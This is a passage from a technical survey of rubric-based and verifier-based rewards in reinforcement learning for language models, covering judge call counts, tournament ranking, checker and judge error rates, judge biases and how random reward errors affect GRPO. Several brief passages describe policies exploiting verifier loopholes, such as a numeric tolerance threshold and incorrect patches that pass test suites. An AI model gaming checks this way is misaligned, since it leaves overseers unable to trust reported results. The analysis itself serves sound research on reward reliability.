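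Developers also choose whether the judge assesses one criterion per call or all of them at once. Separate calls stop a good impression on one criterion from influencing the verdict on the next. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instead puts two responses and every criterion into one call. The judge marks each response pass or fail on each criterion, picks the better response for each criterion, and then picks an overall winner. It cannot declare a tie, so when two responses do equally well on everything, its choice is arbitrary.

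The number of calls for one prompt follows from these choices. The table assumes a seven-item rubric.

| Method | Calls with 8 responses | Calls with 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per response, using a reference or a whole rubric | 8 | 16 |
| One call per criterion | 56 | 112 |
| Every pair once | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair in both orders | 56 | 240 |

Comparing each pair in both orders guards against a judge that favours the response it sees first. Using a panel multiplies any of these figures by the number of judges.

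### Where the rubrics come from

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., Scale AI) generated rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. For each prompt, the model received the question, the reference answer and instructions to write criteria that a non-expert could apply. Each item had a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, and only 13% to 15% of items described pitfalls.

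Training then followed the usual GRPO loop. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored each one, and the score served as R_i in the advantage formula.

The team compared several rewards using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on another 1,000:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
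|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a generated rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a generated rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer probably helps because the model writing the rubric no longer has to solve the problem. Without one, the model might calculate 780 mEq for the bicarbonate question and stop there, and its rubric would then reward response A. The benefit also depends on which model writes the rubric. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%, which closes more than half of the gap between 32.0% and 35.9%.

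These scores are quite uncertain. What seems to be the same configuration scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that generated rubrics are better than physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was also both the training judge and the evaluator, which may favour every method that trained on its ratings. There is little sign that the weights helped much. In the other comparison, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall items left it unchanged. The single whole-rubric rating also did better overall than the weighted sum.

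A generated rubric can repeat errors from the prompt. In one published example, a prompt about the solubility of boric acid includes a request to explain the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The one-sentence reference answer does not mention them, but the rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how immulcifiers change solubility, more than it gives to most optional detail. A policy that questioned the word would earn less reward than one that made up an explanation.

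Weng and colleagues use GPT-5 to write rubrics from prompts alone and still report large gains. Qwen3-4B's score on a creative-writing benchmark, for example, rose from 59.4 to 79.8. Their training prompts covered instruction-following, writing and decision support, where a reference answer would add fewer facts than in medicine.

The same rubric can also work better with one judge than with another. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the Scale AI medical rubrics with five judges, each giving a whole-rubric rating. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

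### Ranking the group

GRPO only uses differences within a group, so it seems wasteful to ask a judge for absolute scores, especially if most of them come out as 7. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, rank the responses by having them compete. For each query, the policy writes eight research reports using web search, and the tournament runs as follows:

1. Code shuffles the eight reports and pairs them off.
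2. The judge reads each pair alongside a rubric and picks a winner, which gets one point.
3. The winners go on to the next round, until one report is left.
4. Code repeats the tournament with a new shuffle, adds up the points, and rescales them so that the best report in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
5. Each report gets an extra point if it follows the required format, and GRPO computes advantages from the totals.

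One tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls, so three take 21, whereas comparing all pairs takes 28. The rescaling in step 4 has no effect when every report follows the format, because GRPO standardises the rewards anyway. A report that breaks the format loses an amount equal to the gap in reward between the best and worst reports.

A single tournament gives a rough ranking. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best report has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting no points. Repeating the tournament with new draws averages out some of this luck.

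The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward and tested it on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports. Before this training, the model scored 32.1.

| Reward | Calls per query | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports scored separately (average of five methods) | 8 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
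| Two tournaments | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight tournaments | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

After one epoch, the 21-call tournament scored six points higher than comparing all pairs, with a quarter fewer calls. After two epochs, it scored nearly three points lower. These differences are hard to interpret because each result other than the average comes from a single training run, and the same 72-billion-parameter model judged both the training and the test. The team also tried five settings in which the judge picked two winners from each group of four. Across all ten tournament settings, the average score was 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, both only about one point higher than comparing all pairs.

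The evidence for comparing reports rather than scoring them separately is stronger. After two epochs, every comparison-based run scored between 46 and 55.1, while four of the five methods that scored reports separately ended between 32 and 41. The exception was GDPO, which standardises each part of the reward before adding them. It reached 50.7, level with the run that compared all pairs of reports.

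The number of judge calls predicts training time poorly. Training took 11.5 hours with reports scored separately, 59.7 hours with a single tournament, 67.8 hours with three tournaments and 88.6 hours with all pairs compared. The single tournament was slower than separate scoring, despite using one call fewer per query, because each tournament call has to process two long reports and each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

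*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the cost of ranking by keeping old responses as a measuring scale. For each prompt it stores a few responses, called anchors, in order of quality, starting with four. The judge places each new response between two anchors, and these calls can all run at once. If several responses land in the same gap, one more call puts them in order. Code then converts the final positions, q = 0 for the worst of G responses to G − 1 for the best, into evenly spaced rewards:

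$$R_i=-1+\frac{2q_i}{G-1}$$

The method extends the scale with good new responses, so the scale keeps up as the policy improves. Over four passes through 1,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt in each pass, it used 36,900 judge calls, or about nine per group of eight. On four writing and chat benchmarks, it averaged 3.8 points more than the best method that scored responses separately. It nearly matched the best of the other ranking methods while using less than half as many judge tokens. Here too, the same model served as both training judge and evaluator.

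All ranking rewards discard how much the responses differ in quality. A judge that rates eight nearly identical responses separately might give them all a 7, and the prompt would then produce no update. If the judge ranks them instead and the rewards are evenly spaced, the top response gets an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, the same as if one were excellent and the other terrible. When the responses hardly differ, those advantages may reflect little more than the judge's noise.

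### Preference cycles

Pairwise verdicts do not always form a consistent ranking, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Noise alone produces such cycles. If a judge picks the better response with probability q in each comparison, independently of the others, three responses form a cycle with probability q(1 − q). At 80% accuracy, this probability is 16%. A group of eight responses contains 56 trios, so about nine would be cyclic on average.

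Cycles can also come from the way a judge combines criteria. Suppose three responses rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on completeness, and C > A > B on clarity. A judge that prefers whichever response wins on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. Repeating the comparisons and taking a majority vote makes cycles caused by random errors rarer but does not remove this one.

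When a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the effect on the reward depends on the method. Counting wins over all pairs gives each response one win, so in a group of three all get zero advantage and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. In a knockout tournament, the random draw decides the winner, which adds noise to the reward unless repeated tournaments average it out. A judge that ranks all the responses in one call cannot output a cycle, but its ranking must contradict one of the three preferences, and which one may change from call to call.

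### What large developers report

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has stopped using reward models that output only a score, such as the one it trained for R1. For tasks that are hard to check, it now prepares rubric-guided training data and uses a generative reward model, a judge that reasons in text before scoring. The policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both jobs. DeepSeek says this gives robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. However, a policy that judges its own answers may miss the same mistakes it makes when writing them.

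Moonshot's Kimi K2 also judges its own responses, but compares them in pairs. Its rubrics combine general values for the assistant, rules against known forms of reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular instructions. The model can weigh most of these against its own preferences. To keep the judge accurate as the policy changes, Moonshot continually retrains it on responses to problems with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment on those problems carries over to subjective ones.

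*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes the judge for the newer Kimi K3 as an agent that writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of two-way comparisons. This resembles Tournament-GRPO, but the description is one sentence long, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work at a company with a competing kind of reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that GLM-5's developers set criteria for chat and role-play, such as creativity and consistency over long dialogues.

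The survey also notes that developers often document these practices only partly. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no information on whether the judges' scores are calibrated in the DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 or Kimi K3 reports. Moonshot lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work for K2.

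## How often checkers and judges err, and in which direction

Gupta and Joshi note that studies of reinforcement learning rarely describe a verifier in enough detail to reproduce its errors. Most published error rates come from separate tests, in which researchers compare a verifier's verdicts on a fixed set of responses with a more trusted standard. That standard may be a human label, a stronger model's verdict or a larger test suite, and it is sometimes wrong too.

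Results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, show the usual contrast between rule-based checkers and judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

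### Answer-matching rules

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in a form their programmer did not foresee, as the string matcher did with "0.5". A wrong answer rarely matches the key by accident.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, and two people who checked 1,000 of them agreed with nearly all. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted 86% of the correct answers. That average fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set, and one checker accepted 47% of correct answers to general science questions.

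The much larger figure in *TinyV*, a study of the Big-Math problems, has a different denominator. Its abstract puts false negatives at over 38% of model-generated responses, but Gupta and Joshi give the figure as 38.5% of the responses that the checker *rejected*. A checker that rejected only 10% of correct answers would produce about the same figure if the policy were right 86% of the time, because only 14% of all its answers would be wrong.

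Many of the correct answers that rule-based checkers reject are rejected for trivial formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, so every rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the default configuration of one widely used library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. These percentages don't estimate false negative rates in training, since policies do not produce the rewrites in equal proportions, but they show that two teams using rule-based rewards may be scoring answers quite differently.

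One of the four checkers also produced false positives that a policy could exploit. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one it could judge when the value was 10,000 or higher. This threshold is not visible in its overall off-by-one acceptance rate of 16%.

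### Test suites and other partial checks

Tests catch only the failures their author thought to look for, so they err in the other direction, by accepting wrong responses. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the public tests that come with programming problems, using responses from two Qwen3 models. It also tested a program that checks logic-puzzle answers for format and permitted values, and a language model that accepts a solution to an olympiad problem unless it finds a mistake. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model against ground-truth labels. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

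| Problems | Check | Wrong responses accepted | Accepted responses that were wrong | Correct responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 8.7% | 20.7% | about 25% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 10.8% | 24.0% | about 25% |
| TACO | Public tests | 12.1% | 64.5% | about 6% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and permitted values | 65.2% | 73.0% | about 19% |
| OlympiadBench | Model looking for mistakes | 87.5% | 46.3% | about 50% |

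The public tests passed wrong programs only slightly more often on TACO than on CodeContests, but the share of rewarded programs that were wrong was three times as high on TACO because so few of the programs for it were correct.

A checker's measured error rate depends heavily on the reference standard. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the base model's programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong. The extended suite was too strict, and treating its results as correct would have roughly doubled the false positive count.

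They also report that an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. This is the share of tasks whose tests the attacker could fool, and it gives little indication of how often an ordinary policy would do the same. Writing more tests is not a safe remedy. When language models wrote tests to catch such patches, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

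### Judges

The model in the last row of the table accepted almost anything. Its published rates imply that it rejected only about 0.5% of correct solutions, but it accepted seven-eighths of the wrong ones. This is probably partly because it had to find a specific mistake to reject a solution, so any solution it could not follow passed by default.

Other judges err mostly by rejecting correct responses. Gupta and Joshi cite tests of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. Huang and colleagues gave small judges the reference answer and asked them about responses that a rule had already rejected. About 17% of these responses were correct, and one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised only 51% of the correct ones.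 Of the responses it accepted, 84% were correct, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 2%. The rule's filtering left hard cases, but these results still make it difficult to argue that judges are inherently lenient. The direction of their errors seems to depend at least as much on what they are shown and what they have to decide.

Judges with similar accuracy scores can err in different directions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on 1,248 decisions about whether a cited source was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim. Six language models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed every label. The judges' F1 scores (F1 combines the share of acceptances that are right with the share of good items accepted) were statistically indistinguishable on factual support. But even judges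 with comparable F1 scores differed substantially in their false positive and false negative rates.

Two judges with the same F1 can err in opposite directions. On a set of 100 good citations and 100 bad ones, a judge that accepts all the good ones and half the bad ones has an F1 of 0.80, and so does a judge that accepts 67 of the good ones and none of the bad. The first would reward a policy for many unsupported claims, and the second would withhold reward from a third of the good citations.

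Rubric judges are usually compared with a panel of stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report that the weaker training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments produced 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical criteria, and 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on scientific ones. The judge was therefore lenient in both fields, and much more so in science.

Judges differ more in accuracy on harder criteria. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of individual rubric verdicts, tested 18 judges on the harder half of its disputed items. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items accepted and the share of bad items rejected, ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the worst judge did only slightly better than chance on these items.

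### Judge biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a verdict as biased only if it shifts with something irrelevant to quality, so a judge that misses a subtle arithmetic slip has made an error but is not necessarily biased. The paper's benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of responses for which people have chosen the better one. A language model then edits each pair, for example by making the worse response longer and the better one shorter, and a second model discards pairs in which the better response may no longer be better. The bias score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edits.

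The benchmark covers 12 biases, including preferences for confident wording, citations, flattery and needless detail. The table shows four of them, the average over all 12, and the drop in overall accuracy, which can be calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Position | Claimed majority opinion | All 12 | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
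| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 35.2% | 21.5 |

The last column matters because the bias score counts flips in only one direction. After the edits, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but it also changed 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. A judge whose verdicts varied slightly at random would make about as many changes in each direction, so much of Claude's 10.2% may be instability rather than bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct, so its flips are overwhelmingly due to bias.

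A reward model's accuracy on unedited pairs doesn't reliably predict its bias. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were right on about 83% of the unedited pairs, but one had a bias score of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

The standard test for position bias is to show a judge the same two responses in both orders and count how often its verdict changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran this test on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and four MiniMax models each changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Position bias affects tournaments and other pairwise rewards, but it can't arise when the judge sees one response at a time.

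Researchers test a judge for length bias by adding words to a response without adding content. Comparing the judge's scores for naturally long and short responses would be less informative, because longer answers are sometimes better. When Yang, Hou and Yang padded responses with a fixed, harmless string, they measured a bias of 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models.

**Own-model preference.** Judges may favour their own text, which Leung and colleagues list as a known bias called "self-enhancement". A strong model's answers may deserve to win, so measuring the bias requires human verdicts on the same pairs. The bias is how much more the judge favours its own answers than people favour those same answers. GRPO's group baseline removes a flat bonus for authorship, but not one that grows as a response gets closer to the judge's own style.

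**Prompt wording.** This test changes the wording of the judge's instructions but not the responses. Yang, Hou and Yang ran only a brief version of it, on LLMBar. The model families ranked in the same order, and the stronger judges were more stable. There is less evidence on wording than on position or length.

### Repeating the same judgment

Even when the prompt doesn't change, a judge's verdict can vary from run to run. The flip rate from a position or length test includes some of this variation, so the test needs a control that runs the judge twice on the identical prompt.

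Yang, Hou and Yang sampled repeated verdicts from the same judge at a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of randomness. They report the correlation between errors on repeated runs, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the judge makes the same mistakes on every run. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

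If a judge is right with probability a and its errors have correlation ρ, two runs disagree with probability

$$2a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, this gives about 10% of pairs at a correlation of 0.7 and under 2% at 0.95. Most of these judges' errors therefore recur when the judge is run again. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. These results are for choices between two responses, and graded scores may vary more.

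### Errors that fall together within a group

Two verifiers with the same false negative rate can have very different effects on GRPO. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct and the verifier rejects 10% of correct responses. If the errors are independent, 57% of such groups contain at least one rejection, and each of those groups produces an update that arbitrarily favours some correct responses over others. If the verifier instead rejects all eight responses together on one prompt in ten, no group has mixed scores, so none produces an update.

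Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because responses to one prompt tend to write the answer in the same form. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. The estimated intraclass correlation, which measures how far errors cluster by group, was 0.53. The usual formula for clustered samples converts this to an effective group size:

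$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53}=1.70$$

Eight verdicts gave about as much information about verifier error as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with text units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

That estimate has two large limitations. First, it pools prompts of different difficulty, which creates correlation by itself. If a checker never errs on half the prompts and errs 40% of the time on the other half, the pooled correlation is 0.25 even if no error influences another. Xin acknowledges this but does not separate the effect of difficulty from that of errors influencing one another. Second, the calculation relied on rule-based verdicts against reference answers, with no human labels, so it may count some of the policy's wrong answers as checker errors.

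A further result from the same data suggests that the choice of rule seldom mattered on these problems. When Xin recomputed the advantages with four different rule-based checkers, switching checkers changed the sign of any response's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. That comparison would miss errors that all four checkers share. (Different judges also share errors, which limits the value of combining them.)

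### Error rates change with the generator

A verifier's error rate depends on the responses it judges. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a judge working without reference answers rejected a smaller share of wrong responses as the model writing them became stronger, falling from 68% to 17%. A plausible reason is that stronger models' mistakes look more like sound work. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

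The rewarded responses do not necessarily get worse as a result. Suppose the judge accepts every correct response, and the generator improves from 30% correct to 80%. With the weaker generator, the judge accepts about 22 wrong responses in every hundred, which make up 43% of the responses it accepts. With the stronger one, it accepts about 17 wrong responses, or 17% of those it accepts. But it now accepts 97 responses in every hundred. If acceptances are independent, about three-quarters of groups of eight receive identical scores, so the judge provides little training signal.

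Rule-based checkers have a milder version of the problem. Huang and colleagues found that one popular checker recognised about 92% of correct answers from models trained to reason at length, clearly less than for weaker models. They attribute the drop to complicated problems that only the stronger models solve, and whose answers can be written in more ways.

Both studies compared different generators rather than following one policy through training. A policy in training also changes in response to the verifier's mistakes, so the verifier's error rates could change faster than these comparisons suggest, or in the opposite direction if the policy learns to write answers in the form the checker accepts. Measuring the verifier's error rates only once, on the initial model's responses, would miss either change.

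## Random errors in pass-or-fail rewards

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is good or bad, so the policy cannot learn to trigger it. In a pass-or-fail reward, such errors weaken the average update but do not change its direction, provided the verifier accepts good responses more often than bad ones. This follows from simple algebra, and experiments on code and mathematics mostly agree with it. One study is harder to explain, because coin-toss rewards raised a model's mathematics score by more than 20 points.

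### How errors shrink the signal

Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. A verifier accepts a good response with probability 1 − FNR and a bad one with probability FPR. The difference between these acceptance rates is Youden's index, J (unrelated to the training objective J(θ)):

$$J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts bad responses more often than good ones. With r\* = 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, the expected observed reward is

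$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*$$

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability s. In a large group, the mean reward is then q = FPR + Js. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of response gives

$$\text{good: } J(1-s)\qquad\qquad \text{bad: } -Js$$

The false positive rate cancels because it acts like a constant added to every response's reward in the group, which leaves the clean advantage multiplied by J.

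GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, σ̃ = √(q(1 − q)). The expected gap between the advantage of a good response and that of a bad one is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{bad}]=\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}$$

A verifier with 10% false negatives and 20% false positives has a J of 0.7. If the policy is right half the time, the verifier accepts 55% of responses, σ̃ is 0.497 and the gap is 1.41. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 1/0.5, or 2. The errors therefore remove about 30% of the signal, which is close to 1 − J.

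At other success rates they cost more:

| Success rate | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, J = 0.7 | Share kept, very large groups | Share kept, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% | 58% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% | 63% |

On very hard and very easy prompts, random errors spread the scores out, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences less than it would with a perfect verifier. Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, keeps 70% of the difference at every success rate. A noisy verifier therefore removes part of the extra weight that GRPO gives to hard prompts.

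The formula J/σ̃ assumes a very large group, but at any group size the sign of J determines whether good or bad responses get the higher advantage on average. A good response and a bad one in the same group get different advantages only if the verifier accepts one and rejects the other. The good response gets the higher advantage with probability (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR) and the lower one with probability FNR × FPR. The difference between these probabilities is J. The expected gap in advantage is J times the average of 1/σ over the groups in which the two verdicts differ, and that average is always positive.

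This holds even when most of the rewards are undeserved. At a 5% success rate, about 81% of the responses that this verifier accepts are wrong. The average update still points in the right direction because it depends on the acceptance rates, which are 90% for correct responses and 20% for wrong ones. The update from a single group can still be misleading. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, the verifier scores it below the average of the other seven about 8% of the time.

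### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this argument from a single update to a whole training run. They treat the policy's responses to a prompt as choices among a few recurring methods of solution, some right and some wrong, and follow the total probability p of the wrong ones. With one method of each kind and learning rate η, p changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

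The factor p(1 − p) appears twice: once because the update compares good responses with bad ones and works only when both are present, and once because probabilities near 0 or 1 change slowly.

If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, the average change is zero and the policy drifts. If J is negative, the wrong methods come to dominate. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to summarise their finding that noise changes how fast the policy improves, but not where it ends up, as long as J stays positive.

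The policy can learn from these noisy rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. On a prompt that it never solves, all the rewards are false positives, and their effects cancel on average.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. If the two error rates are equal, this is right for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. On a prompt that it solves 5% of the time, J/σ̃ falls to about a quarter of its clean value, so early progress would take about four times as long.

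False negatives also slow the final stage of learning. Without them, σ̃ shrinks as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, so each remaining failure gets a larger penalty, and the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to 1/t². False negatives keep σ̃ from shrinking, so the share of wrong responses falls only in proportion to 1/t.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They ran the unit tests and then flipped each verdict independently at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows the average accuracy on 594 held-out problems, where the untrained model scored about 12.8%.

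| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. Compared with the J = 0 run, a perfect verifier added 7.4 points and the run with J = 0.7 added 5.2, or 70% as much. This fits the theory more closely than expected, since accuracy need not rise in proportion to the speed of learning.

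The experiment supports the claim about rate but does not settle the one about fate. Accuracy was lower in every noisy run when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell from 1,410 steps whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than such a small negative value would suggest. This may be because a failing policy writes longer responses. The software gave zero to any response over the length limit, which added false negatives and lowered J further.

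### Which error costs more

At J = 0.3, the verifier with only false positives produced a policy 1.4 points worse than the verifier with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the 1/t² and 1/t rates, but those rates imply that the verifier with only false positives should do better.

The standard deviation offers a better explanation. Suppose every prompt had the policy's initial success rate of 12.8%. The verifier with 70% false negatives would accept about 4% of responses, so the standard deviation would be small and the gap J/σ̃ would be 1.56. The verifier with 70% false positives would accept 74%, so the standard deviation would be larger and the gap would be 0.68. In groups of eight, the gaps are closer, at 0.86 and 0.69, but the first is still larger.

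The order reverses on easy prompts. If the policy is right 87.2% of the time, the same calculation gives the larger gap to the verifier with only false positives. The advice in *Rate or Fate?* to worry more about false positives therefore seems sound for random errors on hard problems, and doubtful as a general rule. The evidence is one comparison at one value of J. (Exploitable false positives are a different matter, because the policy can seek them out.)

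### Why a KL penalty changes the endpoint

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and this pull doesn't depend on the verifier. The push from the reward is proportional to J/σ̃, so it weakens as the verifier gets noisier. The policy settles where the two balance, which is then closer to the reference model however long training lasts.

For example, suppose the reference model is right half the time, and the penalty is weak enough that a perfect verifier would raise the policy's accuracy to 97%. With the same penalty, 10% false negatives and 20% false positives, Rad and colleagues' balance equation gives 93%. If J were zero, accuracy would stay at 50%.

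"Rate, not fate" therefore applies to training with no penalty or time limit. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), by El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, used a penalty and a fixed number of epochs. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips in its experiments lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

### Flipping whole groups

The derivation of J assumes that errors are independent across responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared such errors with ones that affect several responses at once. They trained models on MBPP, the set of short Python problems, with 374 problems for training, 90 for validation and 16 responses per group. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that a program passes, so it has four levels instead of two.

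They flipped test results between pass and fail in four patterns, each at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best and final validation scores against the true tests.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B: best / final | GLM4 9B: best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 / 0.884 | 0.905 / 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 / 0.883 | 0.900 / 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 / 0.881 | 0.891 / 0.869 |
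| All results for one response | 0.864 / 0.863 | 0.866 / 0.835 |
| Each result on its own | 0.854 / 0.852 | 0.875 / 0.864 |

Flips applied to individual responses or results lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while those applied to the whole group did little damage. Several of these settings had only one or two runs, but the difference appears in both models.

It may seem strange that inverting all 16 scores does less harm than inverting one or two of them. Consider a pass-or-fail group in which three of eight responses are correct. The correct responses have an advantage of +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. If the verifier flips every verdict, the advantages become −1.29 and +0.77. The standard deviation is the same as before, so the flip has reversed the sign of every advantage and done nothing else. When this happens with probability f, the expected advantage is

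$$(1-f)\hat A+f(-\hat A)=(1-2f)\hat A$$

At a flip rate f of 20%, the expected advantages are +0.77 and −0.46, and they keep their signs as long as f is below 50%. The factor 1 − 2f equals J because both error rates are f. Flipping the whole group together avoids the further reduction that individual flips cause by spreading out the scores.

Individual flips also give mixed scores to groups whose responses are all correct, which whole-group flips cannot do. With a 10% flip rate and 16 responses per group, this happens to about 81% of all-correct groups. The resulting updates cancel on average but add noise. They probably matter more later in training, because more groups are then entirely correct.

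Plesner and colleagues tested higher rates of whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs at each rate. The table compares the average of two late evaluations with the clean score of 0.890.

| Groups flipped | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

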